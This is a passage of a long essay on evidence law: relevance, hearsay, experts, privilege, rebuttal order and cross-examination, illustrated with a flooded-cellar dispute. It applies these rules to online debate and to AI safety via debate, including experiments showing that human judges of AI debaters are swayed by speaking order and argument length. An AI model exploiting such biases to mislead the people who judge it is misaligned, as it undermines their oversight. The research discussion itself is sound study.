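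Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion clearly false as stated. The proof assumes that looking at the evidence is free, that looking doesn't change the facts on which the decision's success depends, and that the reasoner updates her probabilities correctly. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the usual defence that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost.

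*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes a different kind of exception, for people who cannot put a single number on their uncertainty. Suppose half of all pipes of one make crack within a year, and the fact-finder learns that a particular pipe came from a factory nobody knows anything about. If she allows for every possible crack rate at that factory, her estimate widens from 50% to a range of 0% to 100%, so she may be better off ignoring where the pipe came from.

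A court needs a reason to exclude evidence. The fact-finder might misjudge it, hearing it might be more trouble than it is worth, or excluding it might push a party to bring better evidence.

### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the outcome. Its likelihood ratio can be anything except 1. Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule excludes it, even if the judge does not find it convincing. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, recommended for public comment a draft under which a party would need to show only that the fact-finder could reasonably find the evidence relevant.

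Rule 403, the main general exception, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof.

Suppose the builder laid a bad drain at another house two years earlier. An earlier failure like this comes to light in 60% of cases where the builder's work caused the damage and in 30% of cases where it did not, so its likelihood ratio is 2. A prior probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 2 gives 6 to 7, or 46%. The result depends on the ratio that the fact-finder uses:

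| Ratio the fact-finder uses | Probability that the builder's work caused the flood | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the judge excludes the evidence) | 30% | The builder |
| 2 (the correct value) | 46% | The builder |
| 10 (the fact-finder overrates it) | 81% | The homeowner |

Excluding the evidence amounts to treating its ratio as 1. That is also a mistake, but it does no harm here because the builder should win anyway. The fact-finder will decide wrongly if she uses a ratio above 7/3 (about 2.3), because that raises the probability from 30% to more than 50%. Over all cases like this one, she will be right 67% of the time if she uses a ratio of 10, compared with 70% if she never hears about the earlier drain.

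If the correct ratio were 3, the correct probability would be 56%, so the homeowner should win. A fact-finder who overrated the evidence at 10 would still decide correctly, but excluding the evidence would lead to the wrong decision. A judge applying Rule 403 therefore has to guess how badly the fact-finder will misjudge the evidence and how close the case is, often before hearing most of it.

### Second-hand statements

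Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that it is true. Suppose a passer-by told the homeowner that the builder's crew had laid the last stretch of pipe in the dark. In a federal court, the homeowner generally cannot repeat this to prove that they did. The passer-by was not under oath, and nobody can ask him how far away he stood or whether he saw a different crew.

The hearsay rule also gives the homeowner a reason to find the passer-by. If she could repeat his words herself, she might prefer not to call him, especially if she suspected that he would sound less certain under questioning. A sceptical fact-finder could notice his absence and discount the story, as the judge did with the missing rain gauge reading, but the rule works even if the fact-finder would not have noticed. However, if the passer-by has died or moved away, the court may lose any useful information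 in his words.

American law allows many statements despite the ban. The homeowner can use the builder's notebook against him, because he doesn't need a chance to cross-examine himself. A court can admit a weather station's routine log because the station's staff had good reason to be accurate and no stake in the dispute over the cellar. If the passer-by had shouted to the builder that the slope looked too shallow, the homeowner could also report those words to show that the builder had been warned, whether or not the passer-by was right.

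English civil courts have done without the ban on hearsay since the Civil Evidence Act 1995. A party who wants to use hearsay must give notice, and the judge decides how much weight to give it, partly by considering whether the party could reasonably have brought the original speaker to court. The homeowner therefore still has a reason to look for the passer-by.

### The builder's other jobs

The earlier bad drain is character evidence if the homeowner uses it to argue that the builder is careless and so was probably careless in March. Rule 404 forbids this argument. A fact-finder might give the earlier drain too much weight, or might want to punish the builder for the other house. The builder would also want to show that the earlier drain was fine, and the court would have to try that dispute too.

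But the homeowner could use the same evidence to show that the builder knew what a shallow slope does. The fact-finder would then hear about the other house, and the judge would tell her to consider it only in deciding what the builder knew.

Judges do not always balance these things well. In American criminal trials, the prosecution can sometimes use a defendant's past convictions to discredit his testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that a large number of courts had misapplied the balancing test and admitted convictions that resembled the crime charged or were otherwise inflammatory. In May 2026 it voted 7–2 to make the test stricter. Appeals seldom correct these mistakes, because a defendant can appeal the ruling only if he testified anyway.

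### Experts

An ordinary witness can give only everyday opinions based on what she perceived, such as that the cellar smelled damp. Only an expert can say that the slope of the pipe caused the flood. Diamond and Lempert (2018), in *Science & the Legal System*, describe a similar English case from the 1780s about whether an embankment or natural forces had damaged Wells Harbour. By the third trial, eminent engineers were testifying on both sides, and scientists still cannot answer the question definitively.

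For much of the twentieth century, most American courts admitted scientific evidence only if specialists generally accepted the principle behind it. This test came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the expert's method themselves, for example by asking whether anyone had tested it and whether it had been peer reviewed. A later decision extended this to engineers and other technical experts.

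Rule 702 now sets out four requirements. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not:

- will help the fact-finder
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The phrase "more likely than not" dates from 2023. The committee added it because many courts had been letting experts testify and leaving these questions to the jury.

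In the cellar case, the homeowner's engineer might use a standard formula: the flow through a full pipe rises with the square root of its slope. By that formula, a pipe at a slope of 1 in 80 carries about 1.6 times as much water as the same pipe at 1 in 200. She measured the slope, so this calculation should be admissible. To claim that a pipe at the correct slope would have kept the cellar dry, she also needs to know how much rain fell and how large an area drained into the pipe. If she lacks those figures, the judge could admit the calculation and exclude the conclusion.

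In his essay on these tests for the collection *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff imagines a plumber testifying about burst pipes in a flooded basement. The plumber says pipes burst for only three reasons. He rules out two because he installed and insulated these pipes properly himself, and concludes that the manufacturer must be to blame. His claim that there are only three reasons might fail both *Frye* and *Daubert*, but Rakoff thinks most judges would let the jury hear it.

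Rakoff was discussing an argument by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who thought courts held science to a stricter standard than other evidence. Courts had refused to admit lie detection by brain scan because the research was too weak. Without it, jurors judge a witness's honesty partly by his manner, which many studies have found unreliable. Schauer argued that weak science might still be better than "the nonscience that lurks in the heads of judges and jurors". This matters for exclusion in general, because a fact-finder who cannot use one piece of evidence will rely more on something else. Rakoff had some sympathy for Schauer's view, but he thought *Daubert* had kept a lot of junk away from juries.

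### An AI's opinion without an expert

Suppose the homeowner cannot afford an engineer. She gives an AI model her photographs and the rainfall figures, and its answer is that the shallow pipe caused the flood. An engineer who relied on that output would have to satisfy Rule 702. If the homeowner submits only a printout, it is not clear that Rule 702 applies.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to the printout. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026. A few commenters thought there was no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared the rule would encourage this, but the Berkeley law professor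 Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance the proposal. Most commenters had found the term "machine-generated" evidence too broad, so the committee wrote a new draft that covers artificial intelligence. Under this draft, the homeowner would have to notify the builder and would usually need an expert to explain how the system produces reliable results. In exceptional circumstances, she could rely on other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

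Rule 707 is not in force. The committee wanted to hear from technology experts in the autumn and would have to publish the new draft for comment before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

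Law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed extending the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Courts already have a framework for handling a witness who wants to repeat what another person told her, and Bellin thinks it could also separate good AI evidence from bad. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

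This objection seems weaker for a chatbot than for most software. The builder could give the model the same photographs, add a fact that the homeowner left out, and see whether the answer changes. He would need access to the same version of the model. The committee's draft notes list access and reproducibility among the factors a judge should consider.

### Excluding evidence that is probably right

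Some rules exclude evidence even when it is reliable and the fact-finder would judge it correctly. If the builder told his lawyer that he knew the slope was wrong, lawyer-client privilege prevents the homeowner from asking either of them about the conversation. Courts give up this evidence so that people can speak openly to their lawyers.

The privilege may keep less evidence from the court than it seems to, because a builder who expected his words to come out in court would probably not have said them to his lawyer. It does not protect evidence that already existed, so he cannot hide the notebook by handing it over to his lawyer.

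Similarly, the homeowner cannot prove that the builder was at fault by showing that he came back in November to relay the pipe, or that he offered her $40,000 to settle. If she could, he might leave a bad drain in the ground or refuse to negotiate.

An example by John Allenbach and Richard Zeckhauser, in the collection by Kendrick and colleagues, shows how requiring disclosure can stop people from gathering evidence. A company is considering a pilot project before it bids for a city contract. Its expected payoff is 125 without the pilot. With the pilot, it is 128 if the results stay private and 112 if a competitor can obtain them. A company that expects to have to disclose the results will therefore skip the pilot, so there will be no results to disclose. Similarly, a builder who had to publish every test of his drains might stop testing them.

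### Letting everything in

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought most rules excluding evidence were a mistake. In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he argued that courts should hear all relevant evidence unless doing so would cause too much expense, delay or vexation. If a witness might be lying, the court should question him and discount his testimony accordingly. Bentham also opposed lawyer-client privilege, because he thought only the guilty would suffer without it.

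One rule he attacked barred the parties from testifying, on the ground that their stake in the result would tempt them to lie. That rule would have kept the homeowner and the builder from giving evidence, although they knew more about the drain than anyone else. Parliament abolished the rule for most civil cases in 1851, and few people, if any, want it back.

Continental courts are closer to what Bentham wanted. Their judges generally hear second-hand statements, decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and explain their findings in writing. These courts still recognise privileges and exclude some illegally obtained evidence.

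Damaska argued in a 1997 book that the English and American rules for excluding evidence depend on the institutions around them. A judge can keep evidence from the fact-finder only if they are different people. A trial in one continuous session leaves little time to check a doubtful statement, while a court that meets several times can send for the witness. Partisans may also need more supervision than a neutral investigator. If Damaska is right, the case for exclusion is much weaker where a judge decides alone, as in nearly all English civil trials.

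### Can people ignore what they have heard?

A judge who sits without a jury has to look at evidence before she can exclude it. In 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski published experiments on whether judges can then disregard it. They gave real judges written cases and showed the inadmissible information to only some of the judges. In one case, the judges set damages for an injured claimant. Those who learned that the claimant had demanded $10 million in settlement talks awarded about $2.2 million on average, compared with about $800,000 for the others.

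The judges also had trouble disregarding a privileged conversation, an alleged rape victim's sexual history and a claimant's criminal record, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. But they were able to ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating a suspect's right to a lawyer, and to decide whether the police had good grounds for a search without being swayed by what the police found.

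In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence also affected jurors' verdicts, even after a judge told them to ignore it. Jurors were more likely to comply if the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

Whether people ignore evidence also depends on the reason they are given. In a 1997 experiment, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave mock jurors an incriminating phone recording, then told some to ignore it because the police had made it illegally and others to ignore it because it was hard to hear. Jurors largely disregarded the recording when told it was hard to hear, but not when told it was illegal. Those in the second group may have been able to ignore it but unwilling to, since they had no reason to think it was false. People trying to find the truth might therefore agree to ignore bad evidence if someone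 shows them what is wrong with it, but they have little reason to ignore good evidence.

### Evidence law as a guide to debate

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, compared evidence law with AI safety by debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. Both involve high stakes and a human judge who can be misled. Many rules that exclude evidence exist because fact-finders make mistakes, and O'Keefe argued that the courts' long experience could show which kinds of argument hinder truth-seeking. Designers could train AI debaters not to use those arguments, or a mediator could remove them before the judge saw them.

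One reader questioned whether the rules had evolved towards truth. They might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth is the stated goal of the rules and explains most of them. He said the legal system mostly pursues its other goals through other rules, such as time limits on lawsuits and the high standard of proof in criminal cases. He acknowledged that privilege is an exception, though one that courts interpret narrowly.

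Courts rarely find out whether a verdict was correct, so they have little feedback about which exclusions of evidence help. For centuries, English courts refused to let the parties testify, believing that this kept out lies. Courts still disagree about hearsay, which American courts restrict but English civil courts and most continental courts admit.

It seems safer to treat evidence law as a list of suspected errors that researchers could test. AI debate suits these tests because researchers can choose questions with known answers and run the same debate with and without a rule. They can also restart an AI judge with a file that omits the excluded evidence, which they cannot do with a human who has already read it. The AI judge might still know the excluded fact from its training.

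### Admission rules when everyone can search

If the cellar dispute moves to an online forum, any reader can look up the builder and find a review about the other house. Telling readers not to look is unlikely to work, and a moderator who deletes the link may draw attention to it. In a 1999 meta-analysis covering 5,755 people, Steblay and colleagues found that people who saw more negative pretrial publicity were more likely to judge a defendant guilty. The rules on character, settlement offers and later repairs work only if the fact-finder does not know the excluded facts, so they will usually fail online. Privilege also fails once somebody leaks the conversation.

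Rules for presenting evidence can still work, because they don't require readers to forget anything. Suppose someone writes, "My cousin is an engineer and he says a drain that shallow always floods." This is second-hand, nobody can question the cousin, and he hasn't explained how he knows. A forum could require people to link the original source, say who made the observation and describe the method. The homeowner might instead post a photograph of a level on the pipe, say she took it on 3 November, report a drop of five millimetres per metre, and link the formula for the flow. Other people can check all of this. The cousin's opinion can stay up, labelled as second-hand, much as an English judge would hear it and give it less weight.

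First-hand evidence is not always better, though. Wikipedia requires editors to rely on published sources instead of their own observations, which is almost the opposite of the hearsay rule. This makes sense for an encyclopedia because readers can check a published source but cannot question an anonymous editor. A forum where people can question the homeowner about her photograph has more reason to prefer her own account.

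Linking the original does not help much if the original is fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a working draft of a rule for AI fakes that a forum could copy. Anyone who says that a recording is an AI fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side must then show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. The homeowner could ignore the builder if he just called the photograph fake, but she would have to show where it came from if he pointed out that its timestamp was from before the drain existed.

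The committee has not adopted this draft, partly because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. The law professor Edward Cheng, in the collection by Kendrick and colleagues, thinks existing rules are good enough, particularly as the public learns about fakes. He compares the problem with the courts' anxiety about photographs a century ago. But he worries about fact-finders who distrust certain sources from the start, and an online audience is likely to include many of them.

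Rule 403 also lets judges exclude evidence that wastes time, which may matter more online than in court. Someone can post 40 weak links faster than anyone else can check three. Good's theorem doesn't imply that anyone should read them all, because it applies only to free evidence and reading takes time. A forum could allow each side ten items on each disputed point and let people replace items with better ones. Nobody would have to decide which evidence readers can be trusted with, and each side would have a reason to choose its best evidence. The limit would be less suitable for questions like the repair bill, where the average of all the estimates could be more informative than each side's ten favourites.

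## What does a right of reply add, and who should speak last?

Once the homeowner and the builder have presented their evidence, each will want to respond to the other's evidence, and then to the other's response. This could go on forever, but if it stops at an arbitrary point, the last speaker may have said something that nobody had a chance to check. Courts handle both problems by fixing the order of turns and making each turn narrower than the one before.

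### Replies and rebuttals

A party who wants a court to decide something before trial files a motion. The other side files an opposition, and the first party may usually reply. A further answer, called a sur-reply, normally needs the judge's permission. Under New York's *Rule 202.8-c. Sur-Reply and Post-Submission Papers* (2026), judges will not read a sur-reply filed without permission, and the opponent must not answer it with another unauthorized filing.

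Trials follow a similar order. *Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015) describes it as almost universal in American courts, although the federal rules leave most of it unwritten. After both sides' opening statements, the claimant calls all her witnesses and then the defendant calls his. The claimant may then call rebuttal witnesses, but only to answer what the defendant has just presented. If the defendant gets a surrebuttal, it can only refute the rebuttal, according to a guide from the legal publisher vLex. The claimant speaks first and last in closing arguments because she has the burden of proof.

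Suppose the homeowner moves for summary judgment on the cause of the flood. In the builder's opposition, his hydrologist says that 80 millimetres of rain fell in two hours. The homeowner can reply that the hydrologist's rain gauge was 15 kilometres away. Without a reply, the judge might never hear this, because the homeowner had no reason to mention the gauge until the builder relied on it.

She could also misuse the reply. Suppose she has known from the start that the cellar next door, which has a steeper drain, stayed dry that night. If she saves her photographs of it for the reply, they will seem to badly damage the builder's case, and the builder will have no turn left to point out that the house next door stands two metres higher.

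Courts can deal with this in two ways. They can ignore the photographs, since a reply is meant to rebut the opposition and not to introduce new evidence, as the Northern District of Texas explained in *Jackson v. Triumph Aerostructures, LLC* (2016). Another federal court, in *International-Matex Tank Terminals-Illinois v. Chemical Bank*, called this rule "logical, just, and efficient", because the opponent has no chance to respond and should not have to pay for another round. Alternatively, the judge can consider the photographs and let the builder file a sur-reply. A Department of Justice document (2024) quotes a common test for allowing one, that the matter in the reply "must be truly new".

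Ignoring the photographs may throw away good evidence. Allowing a sur-reply keeps the evidence but can lead to another round of argument. In a lawsuit against the US Environmental Protection Agency, the environmental group EcoRights (2020) argued that the agency's proposed sur-reply would in fairness require still more briefing, so that the party with the burden of proof could argue last. Wright and Johnson explain that US patent trials limit this problem by barring new evidence from a sur-reply, except for the cross-examination of a witness who appeared in the reply. Under that rule, the builder could question the neighbour about the photographs but could not produce a survey of his own.

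Similar rules, such as the federal rule on undisclosed evidence, block other tactics. A judge set out that rule in U.S. Courts' *Memorandum Decision and Order*.

| Tactic | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The builder reveals a soil test for the first time at trial | A party cannot use evidence it should have disclosed earlier, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless |
| The homeowner calls a second engineer in rebuttal to repeat her original case | Rebuttal may only answer the builder's evidence |
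| The builder serves a new theory late and calls it a rebuttal report | A rebuttal report may only contradict the other expert on the same subject |
| The homeowner files 300 pages the day before the hearing | Courts set deadlines and page limits, and usually give the motion and the opposition the same number of pages |

These rules can decide a case by themselves. In an appeal ruling on FindLaw, a man suing a manufacturer over a product had produced his expert's declaration 77 days before the trial date, when the deadline was 90 days before. He argued that it was only a rebuttal, which has its own deadline, but the judges disagreed and he lost without a trial.

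### Questioning the other side's witness

Unlike a reply, which answers an argument or a document, cross-examination tests a person. Suppose the homeowner finds the passer-by who saw a crew laying pipe in the dark. Her lawyer questions him first. The builder's lawyer then cross-examines him by asking how far away he stood, whether he could tell one crew from another, and why he told a friend something different. The homeowner's lawyer can then question him again, called re-examination or redirect, to let him explain answers that sounded bad.

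The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Shortly afterwards he warned, in a passage quoted far less often, that a lawyer may use it to "make the truth appear like falsehood". The legal historian John Langbein dismissed Wigmore's praise as "nothing more than an article of faith", and the judge Marvin Frankel complained, as Damaska did, that cross-examination can discredit honest witnesses. For example, the passer-by might truthfully agree that it was dark, that he was tired and that he never saw a face. A careful lawyer will stop there, before asking the question that would let the witness say he recognised the builder's van.

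Some evidence suggests that the style of questioning common in cross-examination makes honest people less accurate. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, children describing an event they had experienced were 85% accurate when interviewed properly, but 59% accurate when the questions suggested an answer. The interviews were not held in a courtroom, and adults may resist such questions better.

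### Why re-examination matters

*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models when questioning a witness leads to better decisions. In a version of the cellar case that fits the model, there is a 50% chance that the builder caused the flood. An engineer's report exists and points to the right answer 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a video from inside the pipe, which settles the question. Each side pays to search for this evidence and finds either all of it or none. Either side can hide what it finds, but neither can forge evidence.

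If the report favours the homeowner and the video clears the builder, the homeowner will show only the report. If the builder's own search has failed, the judge sees only that report and doesn't know whether there is a video. The judge still rules for the homeowner because, as far as the judge can tell, she is probably not hiding anything.

Now the builder's lawyer may question the homeowner. Harsher questions make her look evasive more often, whether or not she is hiding the video. The lawyer wants her to look evasive as often as possible, as long as the judge still rules against her when she does. So he asks harsher questions until a homeowner who looks evasive is just as likely to deserve to win as to lose.

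In Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example, the homeowner is hiding a video in about 172 of every 1,000 cases in which she shows a favourable report and the builder has nothing to answer it with. Cross-examination makes her look evasive in about 510 of the 1,000, and the judge then rules for the builder instead of for her. About 255 of these changed rulings correct a mistake and about 255 create one, so the questioning itself does not reduce the number of mistakes.

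The overall result is worse than that, because both sides search less. The builder can rely on his lawyer's questions instead of looking for the video, and the homeowner has less reason to search because good evidence wins her the case less often. Re-examination helps because her lawyer can follow up on weak signs of evasion and show that they mean little. This prevents the builder's lawyer from winning with questions that trip up nearly everyone.

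| Procedure | Honest claimant fails the questioning | Claimant hiding evidence fails it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

If the judge had all the evidence, 85% of decisions would be correct, so even the best of these procedures makes up little of the shortfall. Fluet and Lanzi also tried different assumptions, under which questioning tends to make people look as if they are hiding something. Cross-examination alone then gave 71.7% correct decisions, and adding re-examination raised this to 76.0%, still below the figure for no questioning. They conclude that a court should allow both kinds of questioning or neither, or let the judge do the questioning. A judge who can ask the same questions gets the same result as two opposed lawyers.

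The model leaves out a lot of what people value in cross-examination. Its witnesses can't tell outright lies, so it doesn't account for the false stories that questioning exposes or deters. It also assumes a judge who calculates probabilities perfectly. But even without these simplifications, a questioner who wants a witness to fail will choose questions that honest people also fail, unless someone else can repair the damage.

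### The first word and the last

The order of turns could also affect the decision because of how people take in information. The first speaker has an advantage if listeners settle on a theory too early, as Fuller feared a lone investigator would. Psychologists call this a primacy effect. If listeners remember the latest evidence best, the last speaker has the advantage, which is a recency effect.

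Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli tested the effect of speaking order in 1972. Two actors presented the prosecution and defence aloud, and the researchers varied which side went first and whether each side began with its weakest or strongest points. What people heard last convinced them most, according to the Swiss criminology bulletin Crimiscope, and this recency effect was significant in three of the four conditions. But Pennington argued in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982) that earlier experiments did not resemble trials closely enough. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of witnesses and testimony, and found a primacy effect instead.

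In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) gave 221 people a written case about an employee accused of robbing the company safe. Everyone read the same facts once and could not go back. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, citing the published version, reports that 32% of those who read the evidence for innocence last convicted, compared with 40% of those who read a balanced mixture. That difference could easily be due to chance, although those who read the evidence for innocence last also thought guilt significantly less likely. In a second experiment with 332 people, the conviction rate was about 25 percentage points higher when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first.

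Halfway through, Engel and colleagues also asked some of these readers which way they were leaning. About 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards guilt, compared with 12% of those who had seen only evidence of innocence. By the end, the group that had seen the evidence of innocence first was more likely to convict. The readers' early opinions did not stick, contrary to what a theory of first impressions would predict, and they may even have overcorrected for having heard one side first.

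Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, asked 475 law students to sentence a man for manslaughter after reading how many months each side demanded. Both sides' demands influenced the sentences, but their order made no difference, although some psychologists had argued that the prosecution benefits from naming its number first. The students could turn back to earlier pages, as a judge can consult notes.

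A recent experiment again suggests the opposite, that speaking first is an advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates in which two AI advocates accused different suspects in a detective story. Readers chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the advocate accusing him spoke first, and 41% when that advocate spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the correct advocate spoke first may just have been easier.

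Spottswood tries to reconcile such results. He expects a recency effect when people must decide immediately after a lot of difficult evidence, and a primacy effect when the evidence is memorable and there is a pause before the decision, as in American trials. The readers in the theft case fit this explanation, because they decided straight after reading. The readers of the detective stories also decided straight after reading, but they seemed to favour the first speaker.

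Order also matters when speakers can influence each other. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three AI models answer questions in turn over four rounds and then vote, with no separate adjudicator. The same models were less accurate when the strongest one spoke last, because it had less influence over an answer the weaker ones had already started to form. Advocates with fixed sides don't have this problem, since neither is supposed to be persuaded by the other.

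Advocates may gain a strategic advantage by going second. D'Agostino and Seidmann analysed a game in which witnesses cannot lie and both parties can call any of them (*The order of presentation in trials*, 2022). They found that a party might prefer to go second but would never prefer to go first.

### Who should get the last turn?

American prosecutors and claimants normally speak both first and last, which is usually justified on the grounds that they have the burden of proof. In a civil case, the claimant only has to show that her account is more likely true than not, so speaking first and last may more than make up for that burden. Spottswood would replace the partisan opening statements with a neutral description of the dispute, and have a neutral person arrange the witnesses so that the most partisan ones do not come first. He proposed testing these changes in a few federal districts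 before courts adopted them.

Germany gives defendants in criminal cases the last word, and Engel and colleagues think other countries should too, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Not all American states have followed the federal practice. According to a document from U.S. Courts, Florida once gave the last argument to defendants who offered no testimony except their own, and Minnesota gave it to every defendant.

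The experiments don't support a rule that one position is always better. They better support reducing the effect of order, for instance by letting the adjudicator reread everything before deciding. If many people judge a dispute separately, half of them could read the homeowner's case first and the other half the builder's. The order might still sway individual readers, but neither side would benefit overall.

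### Taking turns in writing

An online exchange has an advantage over a spoken one, because nobody has to answer on the spot. If the homeowner says in a live debate that only 30 millimetres of rain fell, the builder may have to leave the claim unanswered. In writing, he can take three days to find the weather station's log. For this reason the blogger tsvibt (2023), in *Better debates*, suggested several rounds, with helpers who check simple facts and track which claims are still in dispute, but described these ideas as armchair speculation. More rounds may not help much if they only repeat the argument, and in some experiments with AI debaters later rebuttals added little.

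One reader of tsvibt's post proposed removing the last word. Both sides write statements of up to 10,000 words and exchange them at the same time. Each then has a day to fix its own weak points and attack the other's, and they exchange again. When neither wants to change anything, they publish the final versions side by side. Neither side can ambush the other, because any new document prompts another revision. But the process might never end, since each revision can give the other side a reason to revise. Readers who saw only the final versions would also miss useful information, such as a claim that the builder made confidently in the first draft and dropped once the homeowner checked it.

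Another reader suggested letting each debater control the conversation for 20 minutes to question the other. Based on Fluet and Lanzi's model, it may help to add a turn in which the person questioned can explain the answers. A written discussion could let the homeowner add two sentences to each yes or no.

### More claims than anyone can answer

The builder can write "this street has always flooded" in five words. To refute it, the homeowner might have to find old insurance claims, talk to neighbours and explain which floods came from the river. A debater can exploit this difference in effort by making so many claims that the opponent cannot answer them all. People call this a Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a creationist known for using it in public debates.

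Equal word limits still let one side make more claims than the other can answer. Suppose each side gets 1,000 words, a claim takes 20 words and a proper answer takes 100. The builder can make 50 claims and the homeowner can answer only ten, so 40 go unanswered even if all of them are false. But a word limit does cap the number of claims, and it may prevent a side from persuading people by length alone. When Liu and colleagues made one side's arguments longer, that side gained about 11 percentage points, but the result was not statistically significant.

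A limit on the number of claims works better. It should be no higher than the opponent's word limit divided by the length of a proper answer, which here is 1,000 / 100, or ten. If the builder numbers his claims, readers can also see which ones the homeowner has answered and whether he has quietly replaced number 4. One of tsvibt's readers proposed a similar cap, with as many rounds as the debaters want.

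Like a cap on evidence, this could hurt someone whose case rests on many small points. Alternatively, the builder could make all 50 claims and the adjudicator could pick three at random to check thoroughly. If half the claims are false, the chance that all three are true is only about 12%. The adjudicator could discount the whole list if any of the three proved false, which would give the builder a reason to leave out his weakest claims. This works only if the claims are similarly important, because a random check could easily miss the one that matters.

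Courts also make it easy to contest a claim. An American defendant can write "denied" against any allegation he has grounds to dispute, and the claimant then has to find evidence for it if she still wants to rely on it. An online debate that treated silence as an admission but demanded a full refutation of every claim would instead reward whoever made the most claims.

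## Who should decide, and how sure must they be?

Once the homeowner and the builder have had their last turns, an adjudicator has to decide whether a drain with the correct slope would have kept the cellar dry. She should favour neither side, but a coin toss would be neutral too, so she also has to be good at judging evidence. She also needs a rule for deciding when the evidence leaves her unsure.

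### Keeping the adjudicator neutral

People are bad at noticing their own bias, so courts don't simply ask judges whether they feel impartial. They have separate rules against several ways a decision can go wrong:

| Safeguard | An error it prevents |
|---|---|
| No stake in the result | The judge owns shares in the builder's firm and rules for the builder to protect them |
| Disqualification for bias | The judge's brother once lost his savings to a bad builder, and she leans towards the homeowner without realising it |
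| No private contact with one side | The builder tells the judge over lunch that the homeowner has made false insurance claims, and the homeowner never gets to deny it |
| Decision on the record alone | The judge looks up the rainfall herself and picks a weather station on the wrong side of a hill |
| Written reasons | The judge forgets about the dry cellar next door, and nobody can tell |
| Appeal | The judge applies the wrong legal test, and her mistake stands |

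Courts apply the first rule strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company, because he owned shares in it, though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. A US federal judge must step aside if she has a financial interest in one of the parties, however small.

Other kinds of bias are harder to prove, so a party usually has to show only that a reasonable observer would doubt the judge's impartiality. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), a coal company's chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a judge to the court that would hear the company's appeal against a $50 million verdict. The judge refused to step aside, and the company won 3–2 with his vote. The US Supreme Court ruled that he should not have taken part.

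These rules can exclude the people who know most. A drainage engineer might be the best judge of the cellar dispute, but she probably has opinions about shallow pipes and may have worked with one of the experts. Parties who choose arbitration over court often pick a specialist anyway and accept the risk of bias.

The rules on private contact and the record stop the judge from relying on information that nobody had a chance to correct, but they also keep her from finding something true that both sides missed. A less strict rule would let her search, as long as she showed both sides what she had found and heard their answers before deciding.

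Written reasons are an imperfect check, because a judge can decide first and think of reasons afterwards, but they can reveal that a correct verdict was only luck. Marrero (2016), in *An Epistemological Theory of Argumentation for Adversarial Legal Proceedings*, repeats an example from the law professor Michael Pardo. Two police officers plant cocaine in a car and testify that they found it there. The fact-finder believes them and convicts the driver, who had other cocaine in the car that nobody discovered. The verdict is correct, but the fact-finder doesn't know what happened. Marrero argues that a trial should give the fact-finder knowledge, not merely persuade her.

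### How often judges and juries agree

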